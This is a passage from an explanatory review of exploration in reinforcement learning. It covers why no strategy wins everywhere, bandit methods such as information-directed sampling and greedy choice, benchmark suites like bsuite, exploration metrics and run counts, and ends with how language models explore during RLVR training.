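| The same, neural networks | ε-greedy and noisy networks, fairly well | Most others | Zhao |
| Unpredictable movement (WindyJump) | Actor-critic, ε-greedy, UCLS, optimistic starting values | Noisy networks | Yasui |
| One wrong step ends the attempt (AlpineSki), linear features | UCLS, optimistic starting values, noisy networks | ε-greedy, actor-critic | Yasui |
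| The same, neural networks | ε-greedy, actor-critic | Bootstrapped DQN | Zhao |
| Many states, with rewards along the way (Hypercube) | Actor-critic, UCLS, ε-greedy | Optimistic starting values, RND | Yasui |
| Long path with small penalties (Deep Sea) | Bootstrapped DQN | Two other neural-network agents | Osband and colleagues |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Pseudo-counts, RND, ICM | ε-greedy | Ali Taïga and colleagues |
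| Other Atari games classified as hard to explore | No clear winner, except ε-greedy in Gravitar | – | Ali Taïga and colleagues |
| Atari games that are easy to explore | ε-greedy, noisy networks | Pseudo-counts | Ali Taïga and colleagues |
| Small rooms, seen as grid codes | Counts, then ICM | DIAYN | Kayal and colleagues |
| Small rooms, seen as images | Policy entropy, by a small margin | Hashed counts, ICM, DIAYN | Kayal and colleagues |
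| New layouts with little in common | Episodic bonuses | – | Henaff and colleagues, cited by Kayal and colleagues |
| New layouts with much in common | Lifelong bonuses | – | Henaff and colleagues, cited by Kayal and colleagues |
| Random images in part of the environment | Prediction error minus estimated noise, RND on positions | Prediction error, RND on images | Bhaskara and Wang |
| Continuous control with a task reward | – | – | – |
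| Rules that change without notice | – | – | – |
| Traps | – | – | – |

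## Why does no single strategy win everywhere?

Consider two environments that look identical until the agent opens a door. Staying outside pays 1 in both. Opening the door pays 10 in the first environment and −10 in the second, and the agent chooses only once. An agent that opens with probability p earns on average

- (1 − p) × 1 + p × 10 = 1 + 9p in the first environment
- (1 − p) × 1 − p × 10 = 1 − 11p in the second

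The best probability p of opening the door is 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, so no value is best in both. Reasoning can't tell the agent which environment it is in, because nothing it sees beforehand distinguishes them. If the first environment has probability q, the expected reward is 1 + p(20q − 11), so opening the door increases it only if q is above 0.55. An agent that always opens doors acts as if q were above 0.55, whether or not its designer considered this. An exploration strategy therefore acts like a prior, a belief about which environments are likely, held before seeing any evidence.

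The threshold changes if the agent meets the same door n times and can stay outside after a bad experience. Compared with always staying outside, trying the door then loses 11 once in the bad environment and gains 9 per round in the good one, so it is worthwhile if q is above 11/(11 + 9n). This threshold is about 0.11 for ten rounds and 0.012 for a hundred. But if the bad door locks behind the agent and the agent loses 10 in every round, the threshold stays at 0.55 for any number of rounds.

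An experiment in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) shows how a bias can act as a prior. The agents searched a grid for a reward dispenser. One agent gave every possible location equal weight. Another favoured hypotheses early in a numbered list, which happened to place the dispenser near the start. In simple deterministic environments, the biased agent did much better. It would presumably lose this advantage if the dispenser were usually in the far corner.

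### What the no-free-lunch theorems show

David Wolpert and William Macready published their no-free-lunch theorems for optimisation in 1997. Roughly, if every possible problem is equally likely, all search methods that never look in the same place twice perform equally well on average.

Suppose there are three boxes, each of which may or may not contain a prize. This gives eight possible environments. If all eight are equally likely and the agent finds a prize in box 1, boxes 2 and 3 each still contain one with probability ½. The agent learns nothing about the unopened boxes from the ones it has opened, so every order of search is equally good. Now suppose we remove the two environments in which prizes and empty boxes alternate. After a prize in box 1, box 2 contains one with probability ⅔ and box 3 with probability ⅓. An agent that searches next to its last success now has an advantage,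 but only because neighbouring boxes tend to be alike.

The same holds for learning from examples. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that if all ways of labelling the data are equally likely, every algorithm's expected error on unseen cases is the same as that of random guessing, which is 90% with ten possible labels. The paper objects to this assumption because someone who had seen a blue sky for a thousand years would have to consider a green one just as likely tomorrow. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) also calls the assumption absurd for real-world situations, which have structure that a learner can use.

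*Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) points out that the seemingly neutral choice of treating all functions as equally likely puts almost all the weight on functions that look like random noise. The paper instead treats all computer programs as equally likely, which favours functions with a pattern. This is also a prior, though a much weaker one than "the dispenser is near the start".

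The theorems are also less relevant to reinforcement learning than people sometimes suppose. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) explains that the analysis of search deliberately leaves out returning to a good point already found, which is how a reinforcement learning agent earns much of its reward. If the three boxes refill after each visit, an agent that reopens a box with a prize earns 1.25 on average in two steps, while one that always opens a new box earns 1. These averages treat all eight environments as equally likely, so some strategies are worse than others across the whole set. The strategies in the door example don't tie at equal odds either, since opening then earns 0 on average and staying earns 1.

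The theorems rule out a strategy that is best without any assumptions about the environment, but they don't show how well a strategy can do across the environments people care about.

### Actions that are poor but informative

UCB and Thompson sampling both assume that an action is worth trying only if it might be the best one. This is reasonable when each action reveals only its own value. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, give an example where the assumption fails. One of K ordinary actions gives a reward of 1, the others give 0, and each is equally likely to be the right one. An extra action gives a reward of 1/(2θ), where θ is the number of the right action. This reward is never more than ½, so the extra action can't be the best, but an agent that tries it can work out the right action from the reward. For example, a reward of 0.125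 means that the right action is number 4.

UCB and Thompson sampling never choose the extra action. With K = 100, they try the ordinary actions one after another and make 49.5 wrong choices on average. An agent that starts with the extra action loses less than 1 in total.

Information-directed sampling finds the extra action by weighing what an action costs against what it reveals. At each step, it minimises

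Δ² / g

where Δ is the expected loss of reward compared with the best action, and g is the expected gain in information about which action is best. The agent may also choose at random between two actions if that gives a lower ratio. In the example with K = 100, the extra action has an expected loss of 0.97 and reveals 6.6 bits, for a ratio of 0.14. An ordinary action has an expected loss of 0.99 and reveals only 0.08 bits on average, for a ratio of 12.

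Information-directed sampling counts only information relevant to choosing an action. Russo and Van Roy illustrate this with a shop that can show a customer any number of products. Showing all of them is always best, because the customer then picks a favourite. An agent that values everything it can learn about the customer's tastes may hide the favourite to find out which product comes second. An agent using information-directed sampling shows everything from the start. A novelty bonus can cause similar waste, since it rewards the agent for discoveries that don't affect what it should do.

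Information-directed sampling has its own bias because it needs a correct prior. It chooses the extra action only because its prior specifies how the payment depends on θ. Without that information, the action looks like any other poor one. The method can also require a lot of computation when there are many actions.

Such actions matter even in simple problems with noise. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016), in *The End of Optimism?*, study linear bandits, in which each arm is a list of known numbers. With two numbers per arm, arm (x₁, x₂) pays x₁θ₁ + x₂θ₂ plus noise, and the agent does not know θ₁ and θ₂. One version of their example has these arms, with true values θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0:

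| Arm | Average reward | What it reveals about θ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | Nothing |
| (0.99, 0.02) | 0.99 | Very little |
| (0, 1) | 0 | θ₂ directly |

If θ₁ is 1, arm (0.99, 0.02) is better than (1, 0) only when θ₂ is above 0.5, so the agent needs to measure θ₂. Measuring it equally well takes 2,500 times as many pulls of (0.99, 0.02) as of (0, 1). Each pull adds only a hundredth as much regret, but the total regret is still 25 times as high. In the long run, the lowest possible regret over n steps is about 8 ln n if the agent can pull (0, 1) and 200 ln n if it can't.

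An optimistic agent soon learns that the arm (0, 1) gives almost no reward and stops pulling it, even though the agent still needs the information that arm provides. Thompson sampling stops pulling it for much the same reason. Lattimore and Szepesvári show that, for suitably chosen arms of this kind, the long-run regret of either approach can exceed the lowest possible regret by an arbitrarily large factor.

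These results concern very long runs. Lattimore and Szepesvári acknowledge that both approaches are close to optimal in the worst case, and they call their own optimal algorithm "extraordinarily naive". More practical methods have since done well on the example. In simulations, *Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence-Based Algorithms for Linear Bandits* (2024) found that its new algorithms had much lower regret than standard optimism and Thompson sampling, and that one was comparable to information-directed sampling.

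### Where greedy choice is enough

UCB and Thompson sampling explore too much in bandits with many arms. When an agent has T steps and at least √T arms, trying every arm even once takes too many steps. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* proves that the best possible regret in this setting grows like √T. UCB can reach this rate, apart from logarithmic factors, if it picks about √T arms at random (100 arms for 10,000 steps) and ignores the rest. If rewards are 0 or 1, a greedy agent that does the same also reaches this rate, and it had the lowest regret in the paper's simulations.

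The proof depends on how many arms are nearly as good as the best. If 100 arms have payout rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, about ten of them pay out at least 90% of the time. The paper shows that each of these ten has at least a 20% chance that its average never falls to 80% or below, however often the agent pulls it. The chance that all ten fall that low is therefore at most about 10%. If even one stays above 80%, the greedy agent can't settle on an arm whose average is below 80%. With eight arms, there may be none that good. In a simulation where rewards also depended on a description of each case, the greedy agent did well with 300 arms and much worse with eight.

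The guarantee is weaker for other kinds of reward. It also requires that very good arms are not too rare. If only one arm in a million were good, a random selection of 100 would almost certainly miss it.

Deliberate exploration can also be unnecessary when the cases an agent sees vary enough. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, consider settings such as medicine, where it may be unethical to give a patient any treatment but the one that seems best. Suppose an agent always prescribes whichever of two drugs seems better for the patient, and it underrates one of them. If patients differ enough, that drug will still seem better for some of them, so the agent will keep prescribing it and can correct its estimate. In a bandit without contexts, the agent might never try that drug again.

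Bastani and colleagues call the condition covariate diversity. The patients for whom the agent chooses each drug must vary in every relevant characteristic, whatever the agent's current estimates are. With two arms and rewards that depend linearly on these characteristics, they prove that regret under greedy choice then grows as slowly as possible. With more arms or less varied patients, greedy choice succeeds only with some probability. They also cite a later comparison on 524 datasets, in which greedy choice had lower regret than a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400.

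Designers may not know in advance whether an agent's cases vary enough for a greedy strategy to work, so Bastani and colleagues developed Greedy-First. It starts out greedy, regularly tests whether its estimates are improving as fast as they should, and switches to a standard exploration strategy only if they are not. Greedy-First has the same long-run guarantee as the standard strategy and explores less on average, but its test relies on the researchers' assumptions about how cases arise and how rewards depend on them.

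### Letting the agent choose its strategy

Greedy-First suggests a more general way to handle the door example. The agent could learn which strategy to use instead of committing to one. *Agent57* (2020) applied this idea to Atari games. Its agent learns a family of policies, ranging from highly exploratory to purely reward-seeking, and adjusts how often it uses each during training. It can therefore explore differently in different games without anyone choosing settings for each one.

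It needed an enormous amount of experience, however. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) lists its scores after 1 billion and 90 billion frames, alongside those of a later agent called MEME:

| Game | Agent57, 1 billion frames | Agent57, 90 billion frames | MEME, 200 million frames | MEME, 1 billion frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 3,094 | 252,890 | 41,049 | 83,683 |
| Asterix | 2,778 | 763,477 | 861,781 | 769,804 |
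| Boxing | 97.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 |

Agent57 trained on ninety billion frames, 450 times as many as Ali Taïga and colleagues used in their comparison of exploration bonuses. MEME's results show that much of this training was avoidable, but we can't tell from them how much of it went into learning when to explore.

Kim, Kim and Sung (2023), in *LESSON*, let an agent switch between four ways of acting:

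- taking the greedy action
- taking random actions
- repeating one random action
- seeking out large RND errors, without regard to the task's reward

The agent learns when to switch by maximising the task reward plus α times the RND bonus. A separate policy learns from the same experience but maximises only the task reward, so the bonus affects what the agent tries without changing the final goal.

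Kim and colleagues tested LESSON, which learns which exploration strategy to use, on 14 MiniGrid tasks and four Atari games. The best fixed strategy depended on the task and even on map size. In a small room with obstacles, bursts of random actions did better than RND, but RND did better in a larger version of the room. LESSON consistently did better than the fixed strategies, although the Atari results come from only three runs per method. In an empty room, it mostly sought out states with high RND error at first, then added repeated actions, and became mainly greedy once it knew the way to the goal. Picking a strategy at random tended to do worse than the best single strategy, so learning which one to use mattered.

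The designer still decides which strategies the agent can choose from. Performance tended to drop most when Kim and colleagues removed the strategy that best suited the task, and an agent that had to learn all four ways of acting from scratch did poorly. The designer also has to set α, and values that are too low or too high slow learning. The agent values RND errors when it chooses a strategy, so a television that keeps those errors high could presumably mislead that choice as well.

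Learning how to explore also requires feedback, and an agent gets little of it when rewards are sparse. Kim and colleagues tested a method that adjusts ε during training. It did better than ordinary ε-greedy in Atari games but poorly in most MiniGrid tasks, possibly because the agent received too little reward to learn a good ε.

Another approach is to use many settings at once. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Parallel Q-Learning*, trained simulated robots in thousands of parallel copies of the environment, adding a different amount of random noise to the actions in each. The noise level in copy i of N was

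σ_i = 0.05 + 0.75 × (i − 1)/(N − 1)

so it ranged from 0.05 to 0.8. All copies contributed to the same policy. This mixture learned at least as fast as each of the fixed levels they tried, from 0.2 to 0.8, and nobody had to find the right level for each task.

The method works because failures in a simulator use only computing time. Among a thousand simulated copies, a few can open the door and the rest can benefit, which isn't possible for a single robot in front of a real door. People also still choose the range of noise and the kind of action it affects. Li and colleagues found that the mixture tended to work less well when actions specified a joint's absolute position instead of a change in position. They suspect that many of the copies then mostly made useless movements.

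### Learning to explore from reward alone

*Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* gives the agent no separate exploration strategy. It proposes three conditions under which the agent can still learn to explore, and tests them in experiments: recurring tasks, a memory, and a training goal that counts later rewards. If the same bandit comes back for 30 episodes, an agent that tests each arm early can earn more overall, so training for total reward can teach it to explore early.

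The experiments used a language model with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned to estimate action values from a record of recent actions and rewards. In a bandit with three arms, the same payout rates stayed in place for an average of n episodes. On a scale where 0 is random choice and 1 is always choosing the best arm, the scores were:

| Average episodes per bandit | ε-greedy | Thompson sampling | Trained agent |
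|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 1 | −0.08 | −0.07 | 0.04 |

When each bandit lasted only one episode on average, the trained agent did hardly better than random choice. When it could see only the last 32 tokens of its record, its score fell to −0.05. The agent did not need to value rewards from later episodes in the bandit, but in a small grid world with holes to avoid, ignoring those rewards lowered its score from 0.67 to 0.41. The paper suggests that the model's outputs vary with the details of its record in a way that resembles Thompson sampling, but acknowledges that this explanation has no theoretical proof.

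The agent still relied on some designed exploration. Its training data came from uniformly random actions, and the experimenters filled its memory with random actions before each test. Random actions are enough to try every arm of a small bandit or reach the goal in a small grid. In a Deep Sea environment with 50 rows, they would almost never find the treasure, so the agent would have no examples from which to learn that searching for it leads to reward. Even in the small grid, some runs never found the goal, and others found it early by chance and then stopped exploring.

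The trained agent's advantage over Thompson sampling also reflects its earlier training on many bandits of the same kind, which let it adapt to how long they usually lasted. That advantage is useful to anyone who will face more of the same bandits, but it doesn't show that the agent would explore well in different ones.

Training can therefore replace a bias the designer chose with one that comes from the training environments. Suppose 80% of the doors in training give a reward of 10 and the rest give −10. Opening a door earns 6 on average and staying outside earns 1, so an agent trained for reward learns to open every door. If only 30% of the doors it meets later are good, the agent averages −4 per door, whereas staying outside would still earn 1. If good doors are green and bad ones red, the agent can learn to tell them apart and do better than any fixed p, but only while the colours continue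 to match the rewards.

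## How can a set of test environments reveal an agent's exploration bias?

To test for exploration bias, the tester picks environments in which different biases would lead to different results, runs the same agent in all of them, and looks at where it succeeds and fails. For example, an agent that opens every door and an agent that opens only green ones behave identically in a building where every door is green and leads to a reward, so the tester also needs a building with some red doors to tell them apart.

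The pattern is easiest to interpret if the environments differ in one respect at a time and the agent keeps the same settings, inputs and amount of training. Deep Sea, the grid with a chest in the far corner, suits this well because a tester can just add rows. With 10 rows, an agent that acts at random opens the chest about ten times in 10,000 episodes, so success is weak evidence of how an agent explores. With 20 rows, a random agent has only about a 1% chance of opening it at least once in 10,000 episodes. An agent that solves both sizes must be exploring better than a random agent.

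One change can make a task harder in several ways. A longer path also delays the reward, so the agent has to work out which of its many earlier actions led to it, a problem known as credit assignment. To separate this problem from exploration, a tester can add a few successful episodes to the agent's training data. If the agent then learns the task, its problem was finding the treasure, but if it still fails, at least part of the problem is how it learns.

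### bsuite

Osband and colleagues built the Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning, or bsuite, to test abilities one by one. Each experiment specifies a set of environments, a number of episodes, and a rule that turns the agent's behaviour into a score from 0 to 1. The 2019 release has 23 experiments:

- Five basic tasks: a simple bandit, recognising handwritten digits, catching falling blocks, balancing a pole on a cart, and driving a weak car up a hill.
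- The same five tasks with random noise added to the rewards, at five levels.
- The same five tasks with all rewards multiplied by a factor between 0.01 and 100.
- Three exploration tasks: Deep Sea, a version of it with unpredictable movement and noisy rewards, and swinging up a pole for a sparse reward.
- Three credit-assignment tasks, including two in which only the first decision matters and everything the agent sees afterwards is a distraction.
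- Two memory tasks, in which the agent must remember one signal for longer and longer, or more and more signals at once.

In most experiments, the score is 0 if the agent's regret is as high as that of a random agent and 1 if the agent acts optimally. For Deep Sea, the score is the share of runs in which the agent clearly beats random exploration. In the main description, the grids come in 21 sizes, with 10, 12, 14, ..., 50 rows. With one run per size, an agent that solves every grid up to 20 rows and none beyond would score 6/21, or 0.29.

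A chart then summarises the results on seven axes: basic competence, noise, reward scale, exploration, credit assignment, memory and generalisation. Generalisation has no experiments of its own and uses tasks from other groups, such as digit recognition.

On such a chart, DQN and Bootstrapped DQN scored about the same on most axes, with a small advantage for Bootstrapped DQN under noise, but Bootstrapped DQN did far better on exploration. Since the agents are otherwise so similar, the way they explore is a plausible cause. A third agent, an actor-critic with a recurrent network that can carry information from step to step, remembered a signal for up to 30 steps. It typically did worse than the other two on everything except memory, so its low exploration score may have little to do with exploration.

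Other parts of the agent can also change the exploration score. When Osband and colleagues changed only the optimiser, the rule that adjusts a network's weights, DQN agents with plain gradient descent did worse in every category, including exploration, than those with two more modern optimisers. A 2023 post on ICLR Blogposts, which used a smaller version of bsuite, reports that a popular software library makes DQN wait 10,000 steps before it starts learning. Some of the easier tasks last only about that long, so the agent failed them for a reason unrelated to exploration.

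The scoring itself favours some biases. In the same post, DQN scored lower the longer it took to reduce its random actions. But most bsuite scores are based on regret, and according to the post, slower schedules might look better if only the final policy counted.

The exploration axis is also narrow. Two of its three tasks are versions of Deep Sea, and none involves a noisy television, rules that change, or a trap. A high score is good evidence of deep exploration but gives little indication of how the agent would handle those other difficulties.

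### Two suites from 2026

Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer (2026), in *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, generate tasks with continuous actions whose best policy is known from the start. They first create a fixed random network that assigns a best action to every state, then reward the agent for coming close to it. States and actions are lists of numbers between 0 and 1. If d is the average difference between the agent's numbers and the best ones, the reward for a step is

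r = max(0, 1 − 4d)

An agent that chooses 0.5 for every number is off by 0.25 on average, so agents earn reward only when they do better than that. Because the best action is known in every state, a tester can calculate the exact regret at every step. If an agent's score stops rising, the tester can use the regret to tell whether the agent has found the best policy or is stuck with a poor one.

The tester can change six properties separately: the number of state variables, the number of action variables, how often the agent receives its accumulated reward, the minimum quality an action needs to earn any reward, how bad an action must be to end the episode, and the complexity of the best policy. Their effects still combine. Suppose the best value of every action variable is 0.5. With no minimum, about half of random actions earn a reward. If only rewards above 0.8 count, the share falls to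 10% with one action variable and to about 0.1% with four.

Pleiss and colleagues tested three common algorithms with ten runs per configuration. PPO performed best when rewards were infrequent, but a high minimum hurt its performance more. Soft actor-critic (SAC), which adds an entropy bonus, had the smallest decline in performance as the number of variables grew. TD3, which adds noise to a deterministic policy, did very well in simple tasks but deteriorated fastest in larger ones. These algorithms differ in much more than exploration, and the paper presents the results as a demonstration of the method. All states in the environments are about equally accessible, with no severe bottlenecks, so the environments can test how an agent searches for a good action but not whether it can reach a remote state.

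Berseth (2026), in *Agentick*, offers 37 grid-world tasks that both reinforcement learning agents and language models can attempt. Each task has four difficulty levels and new layouts for every random seed. The score compares the agent with random play and with a program written to solve the task:

score = (agent's return − random return) / (program's return − random return)

PPO scored 0.43 in tasks with several agents, compared with 0.15 for the language model GPT-5 mini. In generalisation tasks, GPT-5 mini scored 0.44 and PPO 0.16. But PPO had trained on each task for two million steps, while GPT-5 mini had no training on them, so the comparison doesn't isolate any one ability.

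None of Agentick's six task categories is exploration, and the relevant tasks are spread across three of them. CuriosityMaze, where the agent has to cover a maze, is classed as navigation. DeceptiveReward is classed as reasoning, and DelayedGratification and FogOfWarExploration as memory. A tester interested in exploration therefore has to look at these four tasks individually. Harder levels also change several things at once, such as grid size and the number of obstacles, so the tester can't tell from a drop in score which change caused it.

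Memory also complicates these tests. Both standard setups for language models show only the current observation, so a model that walks in circles through the fog may be unable to tell where it has been.

### Measuring what the agent tried

An agent's return can be low because it never found the reward, because it found the reward but did not learn to get back to it, or because it gave up reward to look around. Other measures help to tell these cases apart:

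| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of reachable states, or state-action pairs, that the agent has visited | Much of what the agent visited may be irrelevant to the task |
| Policy entropy | How evenly the policy spreads its choices among actions | An agent can act very randomly and still stay near its starting point |
| Time to first reward | Number of steps before the agent first receives a task reward | Some runs never find one, and leaving them out flatters the agent |
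| Frequency of greedy choice | Share of steps on which the agent picks the action with the best average reward so far | It does not show whether the other choices were informative |
| Suffix failure | Share of runs in which, from some step on, the agent never again picks the best action | An agent that always acts at random almost never fails |

Time to first reward can mislead when the tester averages only the successful runs. Suppose one agent finds the reward after 1,000 steps in half of its runs and never in the others, while a second always finds it after 3,000 steps. The less reliable agent would then look three times as fast.

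Suffix failure and the frequency of greedy choice are most useful together. If both are high, the agent probably settled on an action too early. If both are low, it may be choosing almost at random. Even when its greedy choices are wrong, an ε-greedy agent with two arms and ε = 0.1 has only a 0.6% chance of avoiding the best arm for 100 steps, so it will rarely show a suffix failure.

### Problems with coverage

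Coverage depends on what counts as a state, just as Go-Explore depends on how it defines its cells. Coverage measured by position alone doesn't show whether the agent is carrying a key. If the tester counts every camera image as a separate state, a television showing random static can raise coverage indefinitely.

Continuous states add further problems, which Hollenstein, Auddy and colleagues (2020) examined with artificial data in *How do Offline Measures for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning behave?* They found that one common measure, which divides the state space into bins and counts those that contain data, is of little use in high dimensions. With 25 dimensions, even two bins per dimension make about 34 million bins, so a million data points could fill at most 3% of them.

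Another measure is the average side length of the smallest box that contains all the data. An agent that has visited only two opposite corners of the space gets a perfect score. A third measure is the sum of the variances in each direction, which can be even more misleading. Along a line from 0 to 1, evenly spread points have a variance of 1/12 and points split equally between the two ends have a variance of 1/4, so an agent that skips the middle scores three times as high as one that covers the whole line.

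Hollenstein and colleagues propose comparing the data's distribution Q with an even distribution U:

exploration = −D(U‖Q) − D(Q‖U)

Here D(P‖Q) is the average of ln(p/q) over points drawn from P, where p and q are the two densities. The measure is 0 for perfectly even coverage and negative otherwise. One estimator correctly detected the loss of coverage when many points piled up at the borders, as they might for an agent that slides along walls. Another worked better in a different test, so the result depends partly on the estimator. Even coverage is also not always the right goal. If the tester knows roughly where the reward is, an agent that searches there explores better than one that goes everywhere.

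### Splitting lost reward into two parts

Grams, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation*, measure whether the agent has found what it needs. After each episode, a separate program calculates the best return anyone could achieve using only what the agent has seen so far. If R is the agent's actual return, R_known the program's return and R\* the highest possible return, then

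- exploration gap = R\* − R_known
- exploitation gap = R_known − R

The exploration gap is the reward an agent loses because it lacks information, and the exploitation gap is the reward it loses by not using the information it has. The two gaps add up to the total lost reward, R\* − R.

In their example, the highest possible return is 15. The agent first follows the best route it knows, which earns 9, so its loss of 6 is due entirely to lack of exploration. In the next episode, it tries a different route and earns only 3, but it learns enough to be able to earn 12. Its total loss has doubled to 12, yet its exploration gap has fallen from 6 to 3. The other 9 is the exploitation gap, which in this case results from exploring.

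Grams and colleagues told language models to explore grids of rooms containing balls of different values. In the final episode, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini lost similar shares of the possible reward, 38% and 43%. Claude had missed valuable balls (its exploration gap was 0.29 and its exploitation gap 0.09), while o1-mini had found most of them but was not collecting the best ones (0.06 and 0.38). Since the models were told to explore, o1-mini's failure to collect the best balls isn't necessarily a fault. A random walk covered 69% of the rooms, more than nine of the eleven models did, but had the lowest return.

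The method needs a program that can find the best use of the agent's knowledge, which is impractical in many environments. The formulas also assume that actions and rewards involve no chance. Otherwise, a lucky agent could earn more than the reward the program calculates.

### Reading a profile

Consider three invented agents, each with 30 runs in four environments. Every environment also has an easy version without its special difficulty, and all three agents solve the easy versions in nearly every run. The table shows how many of the 30 runs solve the hard versions:

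| Environment | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea with 20 rows | 0 | 27 | 26 |
| Small maze with a noisy television | 24 | 3 | 25 |
| Bandit whose worse arm becomes the best | 28 | 26 | 2 |
| Rooms with a key in a new place each episode | 5 | 24 | 6 |

Agent A's results fit undirected exploration. Random actions are enough to cross a small maze and to notice that the other arm has improved, but not to reach the treasure in Deep Sea. Agent A could also have failed there because it has trouble with credit assignment, or because its representation confuses some of the cells in the larger grid. Adding successful episodes to its training data would help distinguish these explanations. If it then learns the route, it could represent the grid well enough but had not found the treasure.

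Agent B fails only in front of the television, as an agent rewarded for prediction error would. But the changing images could also disrupt its representation of the maze. The tester can remove the curiosity bonus and leave the television on. If Agent B then reaches the goal, the bonus probably held it back. If it still fails, the images may be the problem, although the agent may also need the bonus to explore the maze at all. A record of how long the agent spent watching the television would help distinguish between these explanations.

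Agent C seems to stop exploring once it has found a good option, which would explain why it can handle a long path but not a bandit whose rewards change. We can check this in its record of actions. If it never pulled the other arm after the change, it had stopped exploring. If it pulled that arm 50 times and still preferred the old one, it was giving too much weight to old rewards.

The rooms with the key are the hardest case to interpret. Agent B may search more systematically than the others, or it may be the only one with a memory. The tester can mark the floor of every room an agent has visited in the current episode, so that the agent doesn't need to remember them. If Agent A or C then finds the key, weak memory was at least part of the problem. If neither improves, a bias such as avoiding rooms familiar from earlier episodes becomes more likely.

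### How many runs are enough?

Agents often either solve a task or fail completely, and averages hide this. In *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024) trained DQN 250 times to balance a pole. About 70% of runs had returns around 20, and the other 30% had returns around 250. The mean would be about 89, but almost no runs had returns near that. With only three runs, there is a 34% chance that all three come from the low-return group.

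The median can be worse. Suppose a solved run scores 1 and a failed run scores 0. With 30 runs, the median is the average of the 15th and 16th results in order, so it is 0 if 14 runs succeed, 0.5 if 15 succeed, and 1 if 16 succeed. Two more successes can therefore raise the median from the lowest possible score to the highest, while the share of solved runs rises only from 47% to 53%. With 15 successes in 30 runs, a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate extends from about 33% to 67%. It is safer to report the number of solved runs with such an interval and to show the individual results.

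Small samples can also make identical agents look different. If two agents each have a 50% chance of solving any run, their numbers of successes will differ in 69% of comparisons with three runs each. Testing in more environments makes at least one false difference more likely. If a tester compares two identical agents on 23 tasks, with a 5% risk of a false difference on each, about one task will show a difference on average.

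Patterson and colleagues estimated how often this leads to wrong conclusions. They ran four algorithms in six small environments, 250 times with every setting, to establish the correct ranking. They then simulated 10,000 studies that used fewer runs and tuned each algorithm separately for each environment. In Acrobot, a task with a two-jointed swinging arm, the ranking was wrong in 47% of studies with three runs, 22% with 30 runs and 1% with 100 runs. In pole balancing, ten runs were enough.

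### One setting for all environments

Tuning an agent separately for each environment also means that the profile no longer describes a single agent. If the tester uses ε = 0.01 in one environment and 0.3 in another, the results come from two agents with different biases. To learn about the agent that someone will deploy, the tester should use its deployment settings in every environment.

Patterson and colleagues propose a procedure for choosing one setting:

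1. Run every setting a few times in every environment.
2. Convert each result to the share of all recorded results in that environment that it beats.
3. Pick the setting with the highest average over all environments.
4. Test that setting again with many more runs.

In the simulations, three runs per setting in the first step and 250 in the last always produced the correct overall ranking of the four algorithms. Rankings within single environments were less reliable. The procedure also showed that one neural-network agent, which looked reliable when tuned separately for each environment, did worse than random play in two of the six environments with one setting for all six. Choosing the setting on only two environments did not work well, because the ranking depended heavily on which two the tester picked.

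They also used the procedure to compare independent noise with Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise, which is correlated, on 28 simulated control tasks. With 30 runs per task, they found no meaningful difference in average performance. Correlated noise did better in ten tasks, but by a large margin only in one, where a simulated walker has to run. The average is useful for choosing a default noise, but a tester looking for exploration bias would want to repeat the walker task with fresh runs to see whether persistent movement helps there or the result was luck.

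### When two versions of a task disagree

Even a careful result may not carry over to a task that looks the same. *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) compares two popular versions of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that must hop forward. In the Gym version, the episode ends when the robot falls over. In the DeepMind Control version, the robot has an extra joint, and after a fall it stays on the ground without reward until the episode runs out.

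With 30 runs per algorithm, SAC learned the Gym version but struggled with the DeepMind version. Two algorithms that learn a model of the environment, MBPO and ALM, matched or beat SAC in Gym but earned no reward in the DeepMind version. Voelcker and colleagues then removed the early ending from the Gym version. MBPO struggled, but SAC and ALM did about as well as before, so the early ending cannot explain most of the gap. The two versions also differ in other ways, and the experiment does not show which of those matter.

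They also tested DIAYN, which rewards an agent for skills that a second network can tell apart. In the original Gym experiments, the robot learned a variety of movements. In the DeepMind version, it moved straight into a different pose for each skill and held it. Voelcker and colleagues explain that still poses are easy to tell apart, and that nothing in DIAYN's reward favours movement when a fall doesn't end the episode. The DeepMind results suggest that DIAYN is biased towards distinguishable states, and that the movement in Gym came from the rule that a fall ends the episode. A tester with only the Gym results might have concluded that DIAYN is biased towards movement.

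## How do language models explore while they are trained by reinforcement learning?

A pretrained language model has learned from a huge body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one). Developers often train it further by reinforcement learning. In one method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several answers to a prompt, such as a maths problem. A program checks each answer, for example by comparing the final number with the known solution, and training makes the answers that pass more likely. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token, and the policy is the model. The reward usually arrives only at the end of the answer.

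A language model explores by sampling each token from the probabilities it assigns, which is a form of softmax exploration. With tens of thousands of tokens to choose from at every step, an untrained network would write gibberish and almost never earn a reward. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls pretraining a double-edged sword. Pretraining makes sensible answers likely enough to earn rewards, but answers far from what the model has learned are mostly nonsense, so training pushes the model back towards what it already tends to write.

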